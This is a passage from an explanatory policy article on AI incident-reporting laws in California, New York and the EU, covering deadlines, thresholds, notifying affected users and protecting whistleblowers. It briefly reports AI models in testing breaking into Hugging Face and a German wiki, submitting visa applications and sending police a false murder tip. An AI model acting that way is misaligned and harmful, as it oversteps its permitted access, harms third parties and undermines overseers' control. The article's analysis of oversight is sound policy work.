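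| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | The same | Voluntary |

The word "catastrophe" makes California's law very narrow. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (the final text also counts serious injuries). A report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. Members of the public can also file reports.

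New York's legislature passed a rather different law, then amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The amended law kept the shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the governor's memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer whose model someone else has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. This is sensible for published weights, since the original developer can't see what people do with their copies.

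The EU's code of practice defines the Act's "undue delay" for the code's signatories. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, and good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm is enough.

### Three cases under the rules

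Most of the embarrassing outputs since Tay would not require a report under any of these rules. The table gives the likely result for a large developer, though no court has interpreted the rules' wording yet.

| Output | California, and New York from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| False answer about warfarin that nobody follows | No report | No report |
| The same answer, and one patient has a serious bleed | No report | Report within 15 days |
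| One post praising Hitler | No report | Probably no report |
| Suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot | Probably no report | Report within 10 days if the developer suspects that its model contributed |

In California, the hospitalised patient's case wouldn't count as a catastrophe, because one injury is far below the threshold. The developer would have to report the case only if the wrong answer amounted to "loss of control", and a model that gives bad advice when asked for advice is still under control in the ordinary sense.

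For the same reason, a death like Adam Raine's would probably not qualify, although the case for reporting it is a little stronger. A lawyer could argue that a developer has lost control of a chatbot that keeps encouraging a suicidal user despite its training. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services, but those counts don't show how many of the users died.

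The European rule covers more because one death or serious injury is enough. It also depends more on the judgement of the developer, which has the most to lose from a report but would decide whether the link was strong enough to require one. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and a company that sincerely believed the same about a similar death in Europe might decide that it had nothing to report.

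Hateful posts are the least certain case in Europe. A single post seems unlikely to qualify, but someone could argue that a day of them, like Grok's in July 2025, breached laws protecting fundamental rights. A false accusation of murder might qualify for the same reason, since noyb argues that such outputs break data protection law. If so, the duty could in theory cover a great many hallucinations, and regulators would probably have to set a threshold.

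Even a wider duty to report individual incidents would work badly for common faults. In the earlier example, a model that fails once in a million answers still fails 100 times a day, and a regulator would learn little from 100 separate forms. Reporting measured failure rates every few months, with a description of the tests, would be more useful for these faults. Developers could save individual reports for serious injuries and deaths.

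### The incident that did not count

The reporting laws have already failed to cover an incident much more serious than an offensive post. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The break-in apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

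OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The European code also had gaps, since its deadlines did not cover events like another incident OpenAI confirmed, which involved a German wiki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

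In November, California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as proposals, so they do not yet bind anyone.

The public may not learn much even when a developer files a report. A confidential report can inform a regulator without helping a hospital that is choosing a chatbot. CalMatters (2025) explains that nobody can get SB 53 reports through a records request. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, with trade secrets removed, and will publish an annual report from 2027. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have.

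### "Not optional"

The White House has made the broadest demand for reports. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 9 October Anthropic told a presidential task force that its models had misused government and other systems. The task force replied that all AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

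The statement didn't define "incident", which read literally could include almost any bad output, and it named no penalty. A company can't be sure it is complying with a rule this vague, and it is doubtful whether a court would enforce a press statement as law.

The visa case also shows the limits of deadlines. Anthropic found the incidents in late September, more than four months after the first application, and told the State Department on 8 October. That would probably have met a 15-day deadline and missed a 72-hour one, but better monitoring would have saved far more time than a shorter deadline.

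### Inquiries in 2026

Regulators can also demand information without relying on a reporting law. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. The agency wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

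The request for marketing materials makes sense because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. It can compare advertisements with internal incident records to check whether a company promised safety it knew it couldn't deliver. This approach could apply to false answers that no reporting law covers. If a company advertises reliable medical information while its own tests show frequent dangerous errors, the advertising may be unlawful.

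On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). These demands are requests for evidence, and the agency has not announced a finding against any of the companies.

A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. California sued separately on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public about how unsafe its products were. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

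In October, the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

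The companies' best defence may be that both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The exemption makes much less sense once a model has entered somebody else's computers than it does for a test that stays inside the laboratory, because a break-in harms the victim whether or not it was part of a research project.

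### Telling the people affected

A developer should contact people directly if a harmful output could seriously hurt them, the developer can identify them, and they can still act on the warning. For example, if a model wrongly advised a patient to take ibuprofen, the developer can sometimes tell that patient to stop, which a regulator can't do.

In the earlier invented example, a pharmacy chatbot's wrong answer about warfarin injured 200 of its 10,000 readers. Suppose the company discovers the error when only half of these injuries have happened.

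| What the company does | Share of readers who get the warning and act on it | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Messages every reader at once | 60% | 60 |
| Messages every reader after 90% of the injuries have happened | 60% | 12 |
| Posts a correction on its website at once | 2% | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but a direct message will nearly always reach more of the people who need to know than a general announcement will. A late message may be almost useless, which is another reason for developers not to wait until they know the cause.

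The notice should identify the bad answer and tell the person what to do next. A patient can call a doctor, and a lawyer can withdraw a filing that contains invented cases. Either can warn anyone they shared the answer with and save the conversation in case they need it as evidence for a complaint or claim.

Developers can find affected users when they want to. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period, and OpenAI contacted them. European data protection law requires companies to tell people about a leak that puts them at high risk. Being falsely told that two drugs are safe to mix is surely worse than having part of a card number exposed, but the rule on leaks doesn't cover false answers.

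OpenAI also sent notices after its agents' break-ins. By 30 September 2026 it had notified 100 organisations, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It wrote to organisations if its models had bypassed their security, might have disrupted their service, or had otherwise harmed their websites. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the notices in batches, starting with these cases, while it continued to review past activity. This is a good model for bad outputs too, because the people most at risk hear first, without waiting for a complete list.

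To contact the people who received a harmful answer, a company first has to find them by searching private conversations, some about illness or suicide. Software can do most of this searching without staff reading the chats, but it can't find people who deleted their history or never signed in. If companies sent notices about every wrong date, users would soon stop reading them. A correction inside the chat is enough for minor errors.

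The person at risk may also be someone who never used the chatbot. If a model falsely says that the government is suing a contractor, the developer should tell the people who read the statement that it was false, since they might cancel a contract. It should also tell the contractor if it can. When Grok altered a photograph on X, X at least knew which account to notify.

### Would companies say less?

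The main objection to reporting duties is that they punish companies for being candid, and events in 2026 give it some support. The task force publicly rebuked Anthropic on the day the company came forward. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) describes growing legal risks for OpenAI after it alerted more than 100 organisations. The FTC sent its first demands to these same two companies. A competitor could reasonably conclude that it is safer to look less hard for incidents and write less down.

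This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had also had serious incidents, which would have attracted regulators however they became public. A legal duty to disclose can even make honesty less damaging to a company. When disclosure is voluntary, the company that discloses looks worse than its silent rivals, but it stands out less if everyone has to report the same events. The objection is more convincing for near misses, which outsiders are unlikely to discover.

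Airlines have to report accidents, but US pilots and other staff can report lesser mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has run the reporting system for the aviation regulator since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report. If the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, unless the event was a crime or an accident or the person has a recent violation. The regulator can still investigate using evidence other than the report.

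AI law could copy this division. Developers would have to report deaths, serious injuries and break-ins, and regulators would agree not to use voluntary reports of near misses as evidence against whoever sent them. California has part of such a system, since under SB 53 developers report to an emergency agency while the attorney general enforces the law. But keeping a report from the public does not by itself keep it out of an enforcement case.

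People who report also need protection from their employers and clients. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but LawAI notes that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. Duball reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face review. OpenAI says the three employees mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. That may be true, but without a protected channel, employees who think evaluators are missing something important have to risk their jobs to tell them.

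The anonymity of the aviation system would be hard to copy. When NASA removes the names from a report, the pilot could be any of hundreds of thousands. Only a handful of companies build the largest models, so a description of an incident will often be enough to identify the company. Removing names would therefore protect developers much less, and the law would have to limit how regulators and plaintiffs can use the report.
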